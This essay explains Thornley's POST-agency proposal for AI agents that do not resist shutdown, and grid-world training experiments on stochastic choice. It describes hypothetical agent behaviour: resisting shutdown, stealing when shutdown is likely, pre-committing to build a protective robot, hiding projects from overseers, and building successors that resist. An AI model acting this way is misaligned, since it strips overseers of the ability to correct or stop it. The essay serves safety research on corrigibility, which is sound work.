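Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, leaves gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent follows a rule called POST, or "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent and its length is the time before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer a two-day life with ten paperclips to one with five, but it has no preference between any two-day life and any three-day life, however many paperclips each contains.

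Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. This doesn't imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random, because in the real world each available action leaves some chance of every possible length. An agent that gave any length zero probability could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw. The agent's real choices are therefore between gambles that include all the same lengths, and the rule allows preferences between those.

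The next step assumes that a competent agent with no preference between different lengths won't pay to make one length more likely. In the same way, if you like every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally well, you won't bribe the staff to make one flavour more likely. Using this assumption, Thornley proves that if one option is at least as good as another for every length, and better for some length, the agent will choose the first option whatever the probabilities are.

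Suppose a misaligned agent cares only about paperclips, and people are about to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but raises its chance of surviving the first step from 10% to 90%.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 1 | Paperclips if it comes after step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because it makes more paperclips that way in both columns.

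This condition, which Thornley calls Neutrality, doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one plan earns the user $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it comes late. With further assumptions, including transitivity, Thornley derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent works out each option's expected utility for each possible shutdown time, then adds these values without multiplying them by the probabilities of those times. The first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

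The result is another weighted sum, but the agent's actions can't change the weights. By choosing the scale for each length in training, designers can make the agent behave as if it had any fixed expectations about when shutdown will come. This avoids the problem with Armstrong's compensation, which makes the agent neglect shutdown. Unlike the subagents with a veto, Thornley's agent can also have accurate beliefs about the button. It doesn't care about changing the probability of shutdown.

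Thornley notes a suggestion that similar rules could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several situations but not between them. In the operator-presence model, the agent would then rank policies by V_P + V_A, on scales the designer has chosen, and ignore p. Earlier, a safe fallback that scored 0.6 and 1.0 ranked below an unsafe policy that scored 0.5 and 0.9, because the unsafe policy made absence more likely. Under the new rule, the fallback ranks higher, by 1.6 to 1.4. But the rule doesn't prevent dangerous compromises, since commandeering the site scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while asking for approval and building without it score 1 each.

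### Recklessness and cheap resistance

An agent that ignores the probability of shutdown may do things that make shutdown almost certain. In Thornley's example, an agent earns money for its user. If it works honestly, it earns $1 now and has a 99% chance of surviving to earn another $100. If it steals, it earns $2 now but has a 1% chance of surviving to earn the other $100. Honest work has an expected value of $100 and theft $3. The agent still steals, because theft earns more if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and more if it survives ($102 rather than $101).

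Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing. Designers would only have to get the agent's attitude to shutdown right on the first attempt, and could correct its other preferences later. This reply works for theft, but not if the agent's first mistake is catastrophic.

The guarantee against resistance holds only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length and better for some length. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. An exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. The agent gains nothing by blocking the button, so it would not block a second button elsewhere.

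The agent may also treat its survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it believes that surviving after resisting would show that it could make ten paperclips in the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 on Neutrality+, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley answers that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist. In a more realistic version of the example, resisting raises the agent's chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points.

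Thornley's agent can also manage the news, as Soares and colleagues' agent did when it built an arm to press its button. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent's second half will be good or bad. After the bad result, it survives and earns nothing more. After the good result, it would earn $3 more if it survived, but people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that protects it only after the good result. Good results then make up a larger share of the cases in which it survives, which raises its expected earnings in those cases from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is cheap enough.

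Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. The agent must be able to commit itself to resisting before it knows the result, because afterwards it would no longer benefit from doing so. It also won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, because secrecy would only help it avoid shutdown, so people should be able to notice and intervene. Thornley gives a similar answer to the worry that the agent might build others that resist. Exact copies would share its neutrality, and training a different kind of agent would be expensive and easy to spot.

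One commenter on the proposal questioned the claim about secrecy, arguing that people might obstruct the agent's projects without shutting it down, for example by destroying a drone it had built. The agent would then have a reason to hide the drone, and the same precautions might help it avoid shutdown. Thornley replied that people who objected to the drone would probably just shut the agent down, since it wouldn't resist. This reply depends on people choosing shutdown as soon as they see a problem.

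Incomplete preferences could also let others exploit the agent through a series of trades, which might lead it to complete its preferences. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is rational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested whether training can produce the required lack of preference in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They placed simple agents in small grid worlds containing coins. In the main example, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed the end by four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

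An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. The researchers instead grouped runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. In each run, the reward for collecting a coin was

0.9^(N − n/k) × (value of the coin / most the agent could collect in a run of that length),

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, n is the number of earlier runs of any length, and k is the number of possible lengths. If an agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row, another long run earns 0.9^5, or about 0.59 of the basic reward. A short run earns 0.9^−5, or about 1.69 times the basic reward.

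The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in either case. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each.

| Measure | New reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in choosing a length (maximum 1) | 0.9945 | 0.199 |
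| Share of available coins collected | 0.900 | 0.936 |

The first measure is Shannon entropy, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a choice made with certainty. A score of 0.199 corresponds to pressing the button about 97% of the time. The new reward reduced the share of coins collected by less than four percentage points, and agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as with the ordinary reward.

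In these runs, the researchers made both lengths equally rewarding by dividing each coin's value by the maximum the agent could collect. Developers of more capable systems may not know that maximum. In a second test, they left out the division and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Randomness stayed above 0.5 when the first coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. The method therefore works with a rough estimate of the maximum.

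The agents stored their policies in tables, not neural networks, and pressing the button always delayed shutdown. The experiments show that training can make an agent choose at random between a short life and a long one. They don't show that such an agent would refuse to give anything up for a better chance of a long life, and that refusal is what would keep it from resisting shutdown. Thornley and colleagues plan to test this in grid worlds where the button delays shutdown only some of the time.
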